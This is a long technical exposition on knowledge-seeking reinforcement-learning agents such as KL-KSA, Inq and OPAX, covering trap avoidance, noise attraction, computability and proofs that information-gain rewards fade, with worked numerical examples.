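An agent whose only goal was good prediction could achieve it by trapping itself where nothing changes. Ring and Orseau describe a prediction-seeking agent, which gets a utility of 1 whenever it guesses its next observation correctly. In a sealed, dark room, it would always guess correctly. Orseau made the same point to Muehlhauser, saying that an agent that jumps into a trap where every action has the same result has learned to predict all of its possible futures. The theorem about untried actions also holds in such a room, since "nothing happens" is the right prediction for all of them. A separate and important result is therefore needed to show that KL-KSA avoids actions leading to inescapable traps.

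The result follows because the agent values information. Inside a trap, all hypotheses make the same predictions, so the expected information gain from every later step is zero. An agent that knowingly enters the trap learns nothing by doing so and gives up everything it could still have learned outside.

This reasoning assumes that the agent knows where the trap is. Suppose the room with button B also has a lever, and the agent thinks the lever is equally likely to lock it in a dark room forever or only switch on a lamp. One pull would reveal which, so it is worth 1 bit. With three moves to plan, the agent compares the following sequences.

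| Plan | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| pull, press, press | 1 + ½ × 0.742 = 1.37 |
| press, pull, press | 0.531 + 1 + ½ × 0.211 = 1.64 |
| press, press, pull | 0.742 + 1 = 1.74 |
| press, press, press | 0.86 |

Under the best plan, the agent pulls the lever, which may be a trap, only when it has nothing safer left to learn. Half the time, the lever then locks it in.

Even if the agent were 99 per cent sure that the lever was a trap, it would still expect to gain 0.08 bits by pulling it. When the first two presses of B give the same result, which happens 82 per cent of the time, the agent expects only 0.03 bits from a third press. So on its last move it would usually pull a lever that it believed was almost certain to lock it in. An agent with a discounted, endless future would behave similarly once it had little left to learn from the safe sources, because the expected gain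 from the lever stays at 0.08 bits until somebody pulls it. In a world with a lot to learn, reaching that point could take a very long time.

"Avoids" therefore means that the agent weighs what it would lose in a trap against what it would learn by finding out, so it can still come to harm in a world it doesn't know. Aslanides, following Leike, notes that any agent uncertain about traps can be asymptotically optimal only if it explores boldly enough to fall into them eventually.

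A trap for KL-KSA is just a place with nothing to learn. If an irreversible action destroyed something valuable but left much that was new to study, it would not count as a trap, and the agent would have no reason of its own to avoid it.

### The agents in a maze

Orseau and colleagues report several toy experiments in the 2013 paper and say that KL-KSA behaved as they expected. Aslanides gives a more detailed comparison in AIXIjs, a program that runs simplified versions of these agents in a web browser. The three knowledge-seekers use the same planner and differ only in their utility functions.

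Aslanides tested the agents on the grid from his experiment with reward-seeking agents, where a single tile gives reward. Before each move, the planner simulated 600 possible futures, each six steps long, with a discount factor of 0.99. For each of the two sets of beliefs from that experiment, he ran every agent 50 times for 200 steps and recorded the percentage of reachable tiles it visited. The agents that knew there was one rewarding tile also knew the layout of the maze. The table gives the mean and one standard deviation.

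| Agent | Knows there is one rewarding tile | Treats each tile separately |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square-KSA | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon-KSA | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

KL-KSA came first under both sets of beliefs, but the left-hand column is weak evidence that it explores better. Once these agents find the rewarding tile, they have nothing left to learn. KL-KSA's expected information gain is then zero for every action, so it moves at random and visits some new tiles. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA stay on the rewarding tile because its irregular rewards are the only thing they still can't predict. Aslanides attributes at least part of the 11-point lead to this difference. The standard deviations are large because the agents find the tile early in some runs and late in others.

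The right-hand column is a better test, because finding the reward there does not end the agent's learning. KL-KSA had visited more than 90 per cent of the maze after 100 steps. Its lead over Square-KSA is 12 points, which is more than ten times the standard error with 50 runs per agent. In the left-hand column, the lead is a little over twice the standard error. However, KL-KSA used only an approximation of information gain. Calculating the exact entropy of its beliefs about all the tiles would have taken too much computation, so Aslanides used the entropy of a simpler distribution, built from each tile's estimated chance of being the rewarding one.

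Shannon-KSA's poor score in that column probably reflects the planner more than the theory. The planner needs the range of possible rewards to scale its estimates, but Shannon-KSA's reward has no upper limit. After v visits to an empty tile, the agent still assigns a probability of up to 1/(v + 2) to a payout there, and the reward for seeing one would grow with the logarithm of v. The agent seeks ever less likely events if the assumed range is too small, and the planner spreads its simulations too thinly if the range is too large. Square-KSA avoids this problem because its reward is bounded.

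In a separate test, Aslanides put a noise source next to the starting position. It emitted random observations from a set so large that each was less probable than anything the agent expected elsewhere. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA watched it and stopped exploring, while KL-KSA explored as usual.

For reasons that remain unexplained, Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA, which do not seek reward, collected more of it on average than the reward-maximizing Bayesian agent with the same beliefs. The only source of noise was also the only source of reward, which gave them an advantage, but an agent that plans well for reward should still do at least as well. Aslanides considered whether the planning code had a fault or the planner somehow found noise more easily than reward, and thought both unlikely. Giving the reward-maximizer 2,000 simulated futures per move did not help. The anomaly concerns reward, not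 exploration, but all the agents used the same planner, so it is a reason for some caution about the other numbers.

### Missing probability

In a large class of hypotheses, some programs stop producing observations at some point, and no general method can identify all of them in advance, so the universal prior has to include them. The mixture's probabilities for the next observation can then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that no observation ever comes. Normalizing rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

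Leike and Hutter use a small example to show that an entropy-seeking agent needs this step. There are two equally likely hypotheses and two actions, α and β. Under both hypotheses, α ends the world with probability 0.9. Otherwise it returns a 0 under the first hypothesis and a 1 under the second. Action β returns a 0 or ends the world with probability 0.5 each under both hypotheses, so only α can provide evidence about which hypothesis is true.

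For α, the mixture gives 0 and 1 a probability of 0.05 each, so the entropy formula yields −2 × 0.05 × log 0.05 ≈ 0.432 bits. For β, it gives 0 a probability of 0.5, which yields −0.5 × log 0.5 = 0.5 bits. The formula counts the chance that the world ends as something to be learned, so the agent chooses β and learns nothing. Under each hypothesis, an action has at most one possible observation, so this failure occurs in the kind of world where entropy-seeking is supposed to work.

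Normalizing reverses the ranking. The probabilities for α become 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, and β's single possible observation gets a probability of 1 and an entropy of zero. An agent seeking information gain would have ranked the actions correctly even with the unnormalized mixture. It would expect 0.1 × log(0.1/0.05) = 0.1 bits from α and 0.5 × log(0.5/0.5) = 0 bits from β, since both hypotheses assign β the same chance of ending the world. The flaw, like the attraction to noise, comes from using entropy as a stand-in for knowledge.

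### How far from computable

With the universal prior, these agents are uncomputable, like AIXI, but some uncomputable quantities are easier to approximate than others. A quantity is limit computable if some program can print guesses that converge to the right answer, even if nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Leike and Hutter regard limit computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal agent, because an ordinary computer can't even gradually approximate anything harder.

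Leike and Hutter prove that, for finite lifetimes and any margin ε > 0, both entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents have a limit-computable policy whose value is always within ε of the best. For exactly optimal policies they prove only a weaker bound, Δ⁰₃, which is one level higher in the standard hierarchy of uncomputable problems. This bound guarantees only that a computer able to tell whether any ordinary program halts could approach such a policy in the limit. They left open whether the bound can be improved, but expected that it can't.

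The two results differ because actions can tie in value. To act optimally, the agent must know which of two actions has the higher value, but it has only a series of improving estimates for each. If the true values are equal, the order of the estimates may keep switching forever. An agent that tolerates an error of ε can settle on either action. Leike and Hutter had earlier found that AIXI is limit computable with the same tolerance, so replacing reward with knowledge does not make this kind of approximation impossible.

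With a short list of hypotheses, a computer can calculate everything exactly except the planning, but KL-KSA still needs more computation than a reward-maximizer. A reward comes with the observation, whereas to find the information gain, the agent has to calculate the entropy of its beliefs at every simulated step. Aslanides estimates that the worst-case planning time grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses for a Bayesian reward-maximizer, and with the square of that number for KL-KSA.

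## Why the reward runs out when one fixed hypothesis is true

An agent that begins with one bit of uncertainty cannot expect to remove more than one bit, however long it lives. The proof that information gain fades uses this fact to bound the total gain the agent expects, and then the average total gain in the true environment. It follows that the reward per step tends to zero. The proof covers any countable list of hypotheses, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

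*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gives the proof for Inq, an agent that seeks an outside reward but also explores. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) gives a cleaner version for BoMAI, a design in which a human mentor does the exploring. The core argument is the same in both and works for any policy, even one that ignores information.

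### The total the agent expects

Write wₜ(ν) for the weight of hypothesis ν after t steps, and w(ν) for its prior weight. In this notation, the information gain of step t is

IGₜ = Σ wₜ(ν) log [wₜ(ν) / wₜ₋₁(ν)].

Let Eξ be the average over the histories that the mixture predicts, and Eν the average over those that ν alone would produce. Bayes' rule makes the mixture's probability of a history, times the weight of ν after it, equal to w(ν) times ν's own probability of that history. Each hypothesis can therefore be averaged over its own histories:

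Eξ[IGₜ] = Σ w(ν) · Eν[log wₜ(ν) − log wₜ₋₁(ν)].

When these terms are added up over steps 1 to n, the sum telescopes. The logarithm that enters with a plus sign at one step enters with a minus sign at the next, so only the last and the first remain:

Eξ[IG₁ + … + IGₙ] = Σ w(ν) · Eν[log wₙ(ν) − log w(ν)].

No weight exceeds 1, so log wₙ(ν) is never positive, and dropping it cannot make the right side smaller. This leaves −Σ w(ν) log w(ν), which is the entropy of the prior, Ent(w). Under the agent's own beliefs, the expected total reward is therefore at most Ent(w) for any number of steps.

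The dropped term is the average entropy left in the agent's beliefs after n steps. The expected gains from the first three presses of button B add up to 0.86 bits, so on average 0.14 bits of uncertainty about the coin remain. The limit applies only to the average, and a single run can exceed it. Heads followed by tails brings 1.27 bits, although the agent started with only one bit of uncertainty.

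### The total in the true environment

The agent's expectations may be badly wrong, so the proof needs a second step. The mixture's average of any quantity is a weighted sum of the hypotheses' averages, and the true environment μ is one of those hypotheses. If the quantity is never negative, the term for μ can't exceed the whole sum. Applied to the total gain, this gives

w(μ) · Eμ[IG₁ + IG₂ + …] ≤ Ent(w),

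and therefore

Eμ[IG₁ + IG₂ + …] ≤ Ent(w) / w(μ).

The same limit holds for the sum of the expected gains that the agent calculates before each step, because received and expected gains have the same average under the mixture. A sum with a finite average is finite with probability 1, and the terms of a finite sum of non-negative numbers tend to zero. So both the received and the expected gain per step tend to zero.

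This step uses the fact that a KL gain is never negative. If the agent's reward is instead the drop in the entropy of its beliefs, single rewards can be negative, but the total is easier to bound. The rewards in any run add up to the starting entropy, Ent(w), minus the final entropy, so the total is never more than Ent(w), whatever the true environment is.

The lemma in the Inq paper is a little more complicated because Inq considers plans of m steps. Plans that begin at successive steps overlap, so adding up their gains would count the same learning several times. Cohen and colleagues therefore sort the starting times into m groups, so that plans within a group follow one another without overlapping. The sum telescopes within each group, and the m groups together contribute a factor of m. Inq also completes a plan only if it happens to choose that plan again at each of the m steps, with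 a probability ρ that is at most a constant η times the plan's expected gain. The expected sum of ρ^(m+1) over all starting times is at most m · η · Ent(w) / w(μ), so ρ tends to zero.

BoMAI is uncertain about both its mentor's policy and the world, so its bound divides the entropy by the product of the prior weights of the true policy and the true world model. If each weight were 1/1,024, this would multiply the entropy by more than a million.

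### How loose the guarantee is

The table compares the two limits with the sum of the agent's expected gains in the true environment, averaged over that environment's own randomness.

| Agent's starting beliefs | Limit under its own beliefs (bits) | Limit in the true world (bits) | Average sum in the true world (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button B, evenly divided | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Button B, 99 per cent sure of the wrong coin | 0.08 | 8.1 | 1.27 |
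| Lamp with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses | 10 | 10,240 | 43 |

In the second row, the sum is nearly 16 times the limit implied by the agent's own beliefs. An agent that is confidently wrong learns far more than it expects to, so the limit needs some correction for the weight the agent gives the true hypothesis. Dividing by that weight, w(μ), overcorrects by a factor of about six in this case.

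In the third row, a lamp lights whenever the agent presses a switch, but it may eventually fail permanently. The agent has one hypothesis for a failure at each of the first 1,023 presses, plus the true hypothesis that the lamp never fails. Each press that lights the lamp eliminates one hypothesis. The agent's actual gains total exactly 10 bits, but its expected gains total 43 bits, because before every press it allows for a failure that doesn't happen. Both totals are far below the guaranteed limit of 10,240 bits.

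The theorem requires the reward to approach zero eventually, but the reward can rise any number of times before then. With the lamp, the first press has an expected gain of only 0.011 bits because a failure is so unlikely. By the 1,023rd press only two hypotheses remain, and the expected gain has risen to one bit, but it falls to zero at the next press.

With a universal prior, the guarantee is too weak to give a useful estimate of when the reward will have faded. If the shortest program for the true environment is 1,000 bits long, about 125 characters of text, then 1/w(μ) is at least on the order of 10^300. This value also depends on the programming language that defines the prior. Leike notes that the choice of language can change the bounds by a constant so large that no finite-time guarantee holds for all languages.

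Prediction improves much sooner than these limits suggest. Enßlin's achieved information gain, which measures progress towards the truth, averages KL(μ‖ξ) at each step. These averages also telescope, to a total of at most log [1/w(μ)], which is 10 bits for the lamp and 1,000 bits for the 1,000-bit program. Lattimore and Hutter (2014) prove a related limit that holds with high probability in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*. For 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, their formula gives a 99 per cent chance that the agent's probabilities for its next observation will be off by 0.1 or more on at most about 1,600 steps.

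The reward can take longer to fade than the prediction errors because it also includes what the agent would learn if a false hypothesis were true. Even for prediction, a limit on the total error doesn't determine when the error will fade. Leike describes the convergence of the universal mixture as both fast and slow. If a 1,000-bit program generates a deterministic sequence, the mixture makes at most about 1,400 prediction errors in total, but no computable function can bound how quickly its remaining uncertainty disappears.

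### The true environment must be on the list

If the true environment is missing from the agent's hypotheses, its prior weight is zero and the second limit disappears. The first limit still holds, so the agent keeps believing it has little left to learn.

Suppose button B strictly alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads, while the agent still considers only the heads-heavy and tails-heavy coins. After each pair of tosses, its weights return to even. The first toss in each pair earns 0.531 bits and the second earns 0.737, so a thousand presses earn 634 bits. The reward does not fade over time because the agent is rewarded for changing its weights, which never settle under these two hypotheses.

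Adding the right hypothesis solves the problem, even if its weight is tiny. The alternation hypothesis predicts each pair with certainty, whereas either coin gives it a probability of 0.09. A hypothesis that starts with a weight of one in a million therefore becomes the most probable after 12 presses.

The usual reply to the objection is therefore to make the list of hypotheses enormous. Leike argues that the class of all computable environments probably includes our own world, since current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable and a finite volume with finite energy can hold only finite information. But Cohen and colleagues say in their paper on BoMAI that this assumption makes the agent "extremely intractable", since it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. A practical agent needs a shorter list, which may leave out the true hypothesis.

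Leaving the true hypothesis out of the prior does not always do this much harm. Leike considers a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number. The universal prior has no hypothesis for that coin, but it has one for every rational bias, including biases arbitrarily close to the true one. The mixture's short-term predictions therefore still become accurate, except on a vanishing fraction of steps. The two-coin agent has no hypothesis that closely approximates the alternating button.

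### The prior must have finite entropy

Any finite list of hypotheses has finite entropy, but an infinite list may not, even though its weights add up to 1. If Ent(w) is infinite, neither limit restricts anything.

The plain universal prior gives each hypothesis a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of its shortest program. This prior has infinite entropy because, up to a constant factor, its weights fall no faster than those of any computable distribution, and some computable distributions have infinite entropy. Cohen and colleagues therefore give Inq a prior proportional to 2^(−K(1+ε)), for some ε above zero. At most 2^k hypotheses have K = k. Before rescaling, each has a weight of 2^(−k(1+ε)) and contributes k(1+ε) times that weight to the entropy. Together they contribute at most k(1+ε) · 2^(−εk), and the sum over all k is finite, so the new prior has finite entropy.

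The change makes complicated environments even less likely. With ε = 0.1, the weight of the 1,000-bit environment falls from 2^(−1000) to about 2^(−1100), which raises the limit in the true world by a factor of roughly 10^30. A smaller ε reduces this penalty but gives the prior more entropy.

The prior needs finite entropy only to keep the expected total reward finite. Leike shows that along the agent's own path, the mixture's predictions approach those of the true environment for any countable list of hypotheses with positive weights, whatever the prior's entropy. If only finitely many observations are possible, the entropy of the mixture's next prediction then approaches the entropy of the true hypothesis's prediction. The expected information gain is the difference between the mixture's entropy and each hypothesis's entropy, averaged over the hypotheses the agent still considers, so it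 also tends to zero. An agent with an infinite-entropy prior can still expect an infinite total, just as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit although its terms shrink to zero.

### The agent must update exactly

The proof uses Bayes' rule to replace the mixture's average with each hypothesis's own. For the sum to telescope, the agent must also start each step with the weights it had at the end of the last one. An agent that reset its beliefs about button B to even odds every night would earn 0.531 bits from its first press every morning, forever.

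A less drastic error can also break the limit. Suppose an agent counts each toss of B as two tosses with the same result. A single heads then moves its weight on heads-heavy to 0.988 instead of 0.9. If B's coin is equally likely to be either kind, the first two presses give this agent an average of 1.31 bits, more than the one bit it had to learn. The agent shifts its weight too far after the first toss, then gets a large reward for shifting it back if the second toss differs.

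A computer can update exactly on a short list of hypotheses, but not on the list of all computable environments. The proof holds for every policy, so an agent that plans badly but updates correctly will still see its reward fade, though it may learn little.

### The laws may change, but the hypothesis may not

The reward can run out even in a world that keeps changing, because a hypothesis is a rule for the whole history and can include changes. "The lamp works until press 700 and then fails" is one fixed hypothesis, and so is "B's coin switches between heads-heavy and tails-heavy every thousand presses". Once the agent has learned the schedule, it gains no information from the next switch. In *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, Lattimore derives learning results for data of this kind, whose statistics change with time and may depend on the entire past. He also finds extreme cases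 in which learning is impossible.

The theorem can also hold when changes follow no schedule. If someone picks a new bias for the coin at random every morning, a single stochastic hypothesis can describe how the biases are picked. As the agent learns this process, its reward fades, even though it still doesn't know each day's bias in advance. To be rewarded for discovering the bias, the agent would have to treat each day's value as a separate unknown, and there would always be new ones to learn.

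### Actions the agent never tries

An agent that presses only button A satisfies the theorem. Its expected gain is zero at every step, so its total is also zero, which is below the limit. Yet it still has one bit to learn about B, and pressing B once would give an expected gain of 0.531 bits. The theorem implies that the agent will eventually learn almost nothing from the steps it actually takes, but this can happen either because it has learned everything or because it has stopped exploring.

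The gap arises because the agent chooses its own evidence. Aslanides notes that a passive learner can overcome any bias in a universal prior given enough data.

If we also require the agent to always take the action with the highest expected gain, then when the gain of the chosen action fades, the gain of every alternative fades too, because it can't be higher. This covers only single actions, not longer plans. The greedy agent that stays in its room pressing button C never reaches B next door, because the step through the door teaches it nothing. Inq avoids this problem by giving every informative plan, of any length, some probability of being carried out. The proof then shows that for each length m, the expected gain of even the best m-step plan tends to zero.

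Accurate predictions about untried actions also require, as with KL-KSA, that the weight of the truth does not shrink to zero. The proof in the Inq paper uses the inverse weight, 1/wₜ(μ), whose average in the true environment never changes. For button B, it starts at 2, and after one toss it is 1/0.9 with probability 0.9 and 1/0.1 with probability 0.1, which again averages 2. A non-negative quantity that behaves this way (a martingale) converges to a finite value with probability 1, so the weight of the truth stays above some positive level. For B, this weight has a one in nine chance of ever falling as low as 0.1.

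Learning about every action can take far longer than learning to predict along one path. If exactly one of 1,024 levers does anything, ten bits are enough to identify it, but each failed pull eliminates only one lever. Lattimore and Hutter prove a general result of this kind for agents that seek reward. For some lists of K environments, any algorithm has at least a small fixed chance of acting clearly worse than the best policy for a number of steps proportional to K log K.

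They also give an algorithm that comes close to this minimum by exploring whenever the remaining hypotheses disagree enough about what would follow. For a finite list of environments, their formula limits the number of steps on which the algorithm falls well short of the best possible value. With 1,024 environments, rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the algorithm falls short by more than 0.1 on fewer than about 4 trillion steps, with 90 per cent confidence.

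## Unknowns that are continuous or keep changing

The proof that information gain runs out works only if the true hypothesis starts with a probability above zero. Lengths, temperatures and many other quantities can take any value in a range, and an agent that spreads its belief smoothly over the range gives each exact value a probability of zero. Its prior also has infinite entropy, because no finite number of bits would single out one exact value. The bound Ent(w) / w(μ) is then undefined. The reward for each observation can still fade, but proving this requires a different argument, and the total reward may grow without bound.

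### A fading reward with an infinite total

Suppose an agent keeps weighing the same stone on an unreliable scale. Each reading is the true weight plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, and the agent's belief before the first reading is a Gaussian that also has a variance of 1. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, derive the information gain from one reading in this setting:

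gain = ½ ln(1 + v/σ²).

Here v is the variance of the agent's belief about the weight (epistemic uncertainty), and σ² is the variance of the noise (aleatoric uncertainty). The formula is used to decide which stored experiences an agent should learn from again. If the agent is equally uncertain about two quantities, it should sample the less noisy one, because it learns more from each sample.

After n − 1 readings the variance of the belief is 1/n, so the nth reading yields ½ ln(1 + 1/n) nats. Since 1 + 1/n equals (n + 1)/n, the intermediate terms cancel in the sum, and the total gain after N readings is ½ ln(N + 1).

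| Readings so far | Standard deviation of the belief | Gain from the latest reading (nats) | Total gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.048 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.0000005 | 6.9 |

Each time the number of readings grows a hundredfold, the agent learns the weight to roughly one more decimal place and receives another 2.3 nats (ln 10) of reward. The weight has no last decimal place, so the total reward has no limit, even though the reward per reading tends to zero.

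Each reading lowers the entropy of the belief by an amount that doesn't depend on what the scale shows. For the first reading, this is 0.35 nats. The KL gain does depend on the result. For the first reading, it is 0.10 nats if the result is exactly what the agent expected and larger if the result is more surprising, and it also averages 0.35 nats.

Rounding restores a limit on the total information the agent can expect to gain. If the weight could only be a multiple of 0.001, the hypotheses would form a countable list with an entropy of about 8.3 nats, and the agent could not expect to gain more than that. The rounded and unrounded totals would stay close for roughly the first million readings, until the agent's uncertainty was as small as a single 0.001 step. An agent in a computer always works with rounded numbers, so its total is finite, but in practice it may never get near the limit.

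The same slow growth appears when an agent has many numbers to learn. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, study an agent that learns a table of transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. The gain from one more visit to an entry of the table falls at least as fast as 1/n. If there are X states, A actions and H steps in an episode, and an action never has more than Γ possible successors, the total gain over K episodes is at most

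Γ · X · A · H · (1 + ln K).

With 10 states, 4 actions, 5 steps and 3 successors, this comes to about 4,700 nats for a thousand episodes and 8,900 for a million.

The total information gain doesn't reliably show how much the agent ends up knowing. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup the agent can either find out whether the alarm will ever ring or play with a random display, and it hears the alarm in both cases. There are countably many possible delays, and with the paper's prior, the expected total gain is exactly two bits for every policy. An agent that plays also gains two bits on average, because after a long silence it becomes almost sure that the alarm will never ring. But no finite silence rules out a later ring, so this agent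 may never settle the question. The total for the stone, in contrast, is infinite, and the agent learns the weight as accurately as it likes.

### Learning a function: what Caron and colleagues prove

A robot usually has to learn a function, not a single number, because its next state depends on its present state and its action. Caron and colleagues assume that

next state = f(state, action) + noise,

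where f is an unknown fixed function and the noise is Gaussian with a fixed variance. For a cart on a track, f might give the next position for each present position and push, and the noise might come from slipping wheels. The agent has a prior over f and over the noise variance, and updates both by Bayes' rule.

In their basic result, Caron and colleagues conclude that the information gain from a transition tends to zero under two conditions, which they take from a 1965 theorem by Lorraine Schwartz. These conditions make the posterior consistent, meaning that as data accumulate, the probability it gives to alternatives farther than any chosen distance from the truth tends to zero. First, the prior must give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, with closeness measured by KL divergence. This replaces the earlier demand for positive weight on the truth itself. Second, there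 must be statistical tests that distinguish the truth from more distant alternatives, with error probabilities that shrink exponentially.

A corollary covers agents that add information gain to a task reward. A policy's value is its expected discounted reward, and a bonus for learning distorts it. Caron and colleagues conclude that as the bonus fades, the value with the bonus converges to the value for the task alone. This convergence depends on discounting. If no future bonus exceeds b and the discount factor is 0.99, all future bonuses together add at most 100b. After a thousand readings of the stone, the discounted future gain is about 0.05 nats. Without discounting, the future gain is infinite both at the start and after a thousand readings.

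They also give a rate. Let d be the number of state and action variables, and α the smoothness of f, roughly the number of derivatives it has. With a Gaussian process prior (a distribution over functions that makes nearby inputs have similar outputs) of a type called Matérn, the gain tends to zero at the rate

n^(−1/(2 + d/α)).

To cut this quantity tenfold, the agent needs 10^(2 + d/α) times as much data. With α = 2, that is 1,000 times as much for two variables and 10^12 times as much for twenty. Greater smoothness can offset higher dimension. With twenty variables and α = 20, the factor is again 1,000.

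The reward itself probably falls faster than these factors suggest. The rate comes from a theorem about how quickly the posterior converges to f, and Caron and colleagues apply it unchanged to the information gain. But the gain behaves like the square of the error. For the stone, the standard deviation falls as 1/√n while the gain falls as 1/(2n). Kandemir and Çelikok find the same relation for transition probabilities and compare it to that between a variance and a standard deviation. If it holds for f as well, a tenfold cut in the gain takes about 32 times the data with two variables and a million times with twenty. A factor of a million is far less than 10^12, but it is still more data than most robots can collect.

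### Where consistency is not enough

The fading result is plausible, but its proof needs a stronger assumption than consistency. In the appendix, Caron and colleagues treat information gain as a continuous function of the unknown parameter, so that it converges when an estimate of the parameter does. But information gain depends on the agent's whole belief distribution before and after an observation, and two such distributions can both lie very close to the truth and still differ greatly in relative terms.

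Suppose an agent wants to know a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and each observation reveals the next binary digit. After n observations its belief covers an interval of width 2^(−n), so the posterior is consistent and converges to the true number exponentially fast. But each new digit halves the interval, so the agent gains ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats from every observation, no matter how many it has already made. This example has no noise, so it lies outside the model that Caron and colleagues use, but it shows that consistency alone does not make the reward fade.

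The last step of the proof has a related problem. Once the agent has learned the truth, its belief is a point mass, with all the probability on one value. Caron and colleagues set the gain from a further observation to the entropy of this point mass minus itself, which they take to be zero. But the entropy of a continuous quantity is calculated from probability densities and can be negative. For a point mass it is minus infinity, so the subtraction is undefined. For the stone, the entropy of the belief falls from 1.42 nats before the first reading to −5.49 nats after a million. It never settles at a final value, but it falls more and more slowly, so the gain from each new reading fades.

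Most of the argument works again if observations have noise of fixed variance σ². If the agent's prediction of f at some input has variance v, a single noisy observation there has an expected gain of at most ½ ln(1 + v/σ²), even if the belief isn't Gaussian. It is therefore enough to show that v tends to zero. This limit does not apply to the digits because each one arrives without noise. Consistency alone does not guarantee that v shrinks, since a tiny leftover probability on extremely distant values can keep the variance large. Consistency is enough if f can only take values in a bounded range and the measure of distance controls the error at that input.

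That last condition depends on where the data come from. If a cart never leaves the left half of its track, its reward runs out while it still has much to learn, as happens to the agent that never presses button B. No test on data from the left can separate two functions that differ only on the right, so Schwartz's conditions fail for the function as a whole. For the rewards the agent actually receives to fade, the data need to cover only the places it keeps visiting. For the claim about values to hold, the data must cover every place the policy in question might go.

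Caron and colleagues note that the rate also assumes passive sampling, in which inputs arrive at random and don't depend on what the learner has found so far. An agent chooses its inputs, and each state depends on the one before. Choosing can help. Caron and colleagues cite a result by Willett, Nowak and Castro that, for functions made of flat pieces, active sampling improves the best guaranteed rate from n^(−1/d) to n^(−1/(d−1)). Reducing the error tenfold then takes 10 times the data instead of 100 with two variables, and 10^19 times instead of 10^20 with twenty. But an agent that chooses badly can do worse than random sampling, so a full guarantee has to specify how the agent explores.

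### OPAX: a guarantee that includes the exploring

*Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2023) proves such a guarantee for an algorithm called OPAX. It also assumes a fixed function with additive noise. The agent acts in episodes of T steps and updates its model after each episode. For every state and action, the model gives a prediction and a standard deviation that measures epistemic uncertainty. The agent looks for the plan with the largest sum of ln(1 + v/σ²) over all steps and state variables. Half of this sum is an upper limit on the episode's information gain.

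To plan, the agent must predict where each action will lead, but it doesn't yet know f. If it used only its best estimate of f, it could miss an informative region that the estimate wrongly showed as unreachable. OPAX lets the planner choose, at every step, any next state within the model's margin of error, and the planner chooses those that make the plan most informative. With high probability, the predicted information gain is at least as large as the best plan could actually achieve. The prediction may be too high, but the possible error depends on the agent's uncertainty along the path it takes, and data from that path reduce that uncertainty.

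The proof then limits the expected gain of the most informative policy available in episode N. For Gaussian process models, the corresponding limit on the remaining uncertainty is proportional to

β · T^(3/2) · √(γ/N),

where β sets the width of the model's margin of error and γ is the largest total information gain that any N episodes of data could bring. Both may grow with N. For the stone, with one reading per episode, γ is exactly ½ ln(N + 1). It has no upper limit, but γ/N falls from 0.023 after 100 readings to 0.000007 after a million. The countable proof needed a finite total. This one needs only a total that grows much more slowly than the number of observations.

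For some common Gaussian processes, including those that assume very smooth functions, γ grows no faster than a power of ln N. Sukhija and colleagues prove that the uncertainty then tends to zero at every state and action the agent could reach within T steps. This includes actions the agent has not tried, whereas the consistency argument had to assume that the data already covered them.

| | Caron and colleagues | Sukhija and colleagues |
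|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | Passive sampling, for the rate | Plans that seek information |
| What fades | Gain from a transition | Gain of the best plan, and the model's uncertainty |
| Where it fades | Wherever the data make beliefs converge | Everything reachable within T steps |
| Main conditions | Consistent posterior, fixed f | Reliable margins of error, slowly growing γ, fixed f |

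The guarantee doesn't cover places that take more than T steps to reach. The agent also starts afresh each episode, so it never faces a permanent trap. The model's margins of error must contain the true function at all times, with high probability. Gaussian processes meet this condition if f is regular enough for the chosen process. If the noise is not Gaussian but has similarly thin tails, the bound includes the factor β^T. With β = 2 and 50 steps, that factor is about 10^15, so the bound is of little use for any realistic number of episodes.

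Sukhija and colleagues tested this fading on a simulated pendulum, measuring the largest uncertainty left among its reachable states over ten runs per method. Random actions reduced the uncertainty more slowly than any method that planned for information. With Gaussian processes, all the planning methods did well, whether or not they were optimistic. The uncertainty also shrank with ensembles of neural networks, for which nobody has a general limit on the total information gain, and OPAX ended with slightly less uncertainty than the other methods. Optimism therefore seems to matter more for the proof than for performance on a task this small.

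Another experiment used a simulated robot arm with four blocks, whose state has 58 dimensions. After exploring with OPAX, the arm could pick up, throw and flip blocks at least as successfully as with the best competing method. This would look infeasible under a worst-case rate for 58 variables, so the function the arm had to learn was presumably much simpler than the worst case. However, the experiment measured success at three tasks, and an agent can succeed at these while much of the state space remains unknown.

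### When the world restores the uncertainty

All these results assume that f stays the same. Suppose the agent replaces the stone with a dish of water that gains and loses moisture at random, so that its weight takes a Gaussian step with a variance of 1 between readings. Each reading still removes uncertainty, but each step now adds some. If the variance of the belief is v just before a reading, it is v/(v + 1) just after, and the next step adds 1. The belief settles where these balance:

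v = v/(v + 1) + 1, which gives v = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618.

The agent then gains ½ ln(2.618) ≈ 0.48 nats about the dish's current weight from each reading, however long it has been watching. Over a million readings, this adds up to about 481,000 nats, compared with 6.9 for the stone.

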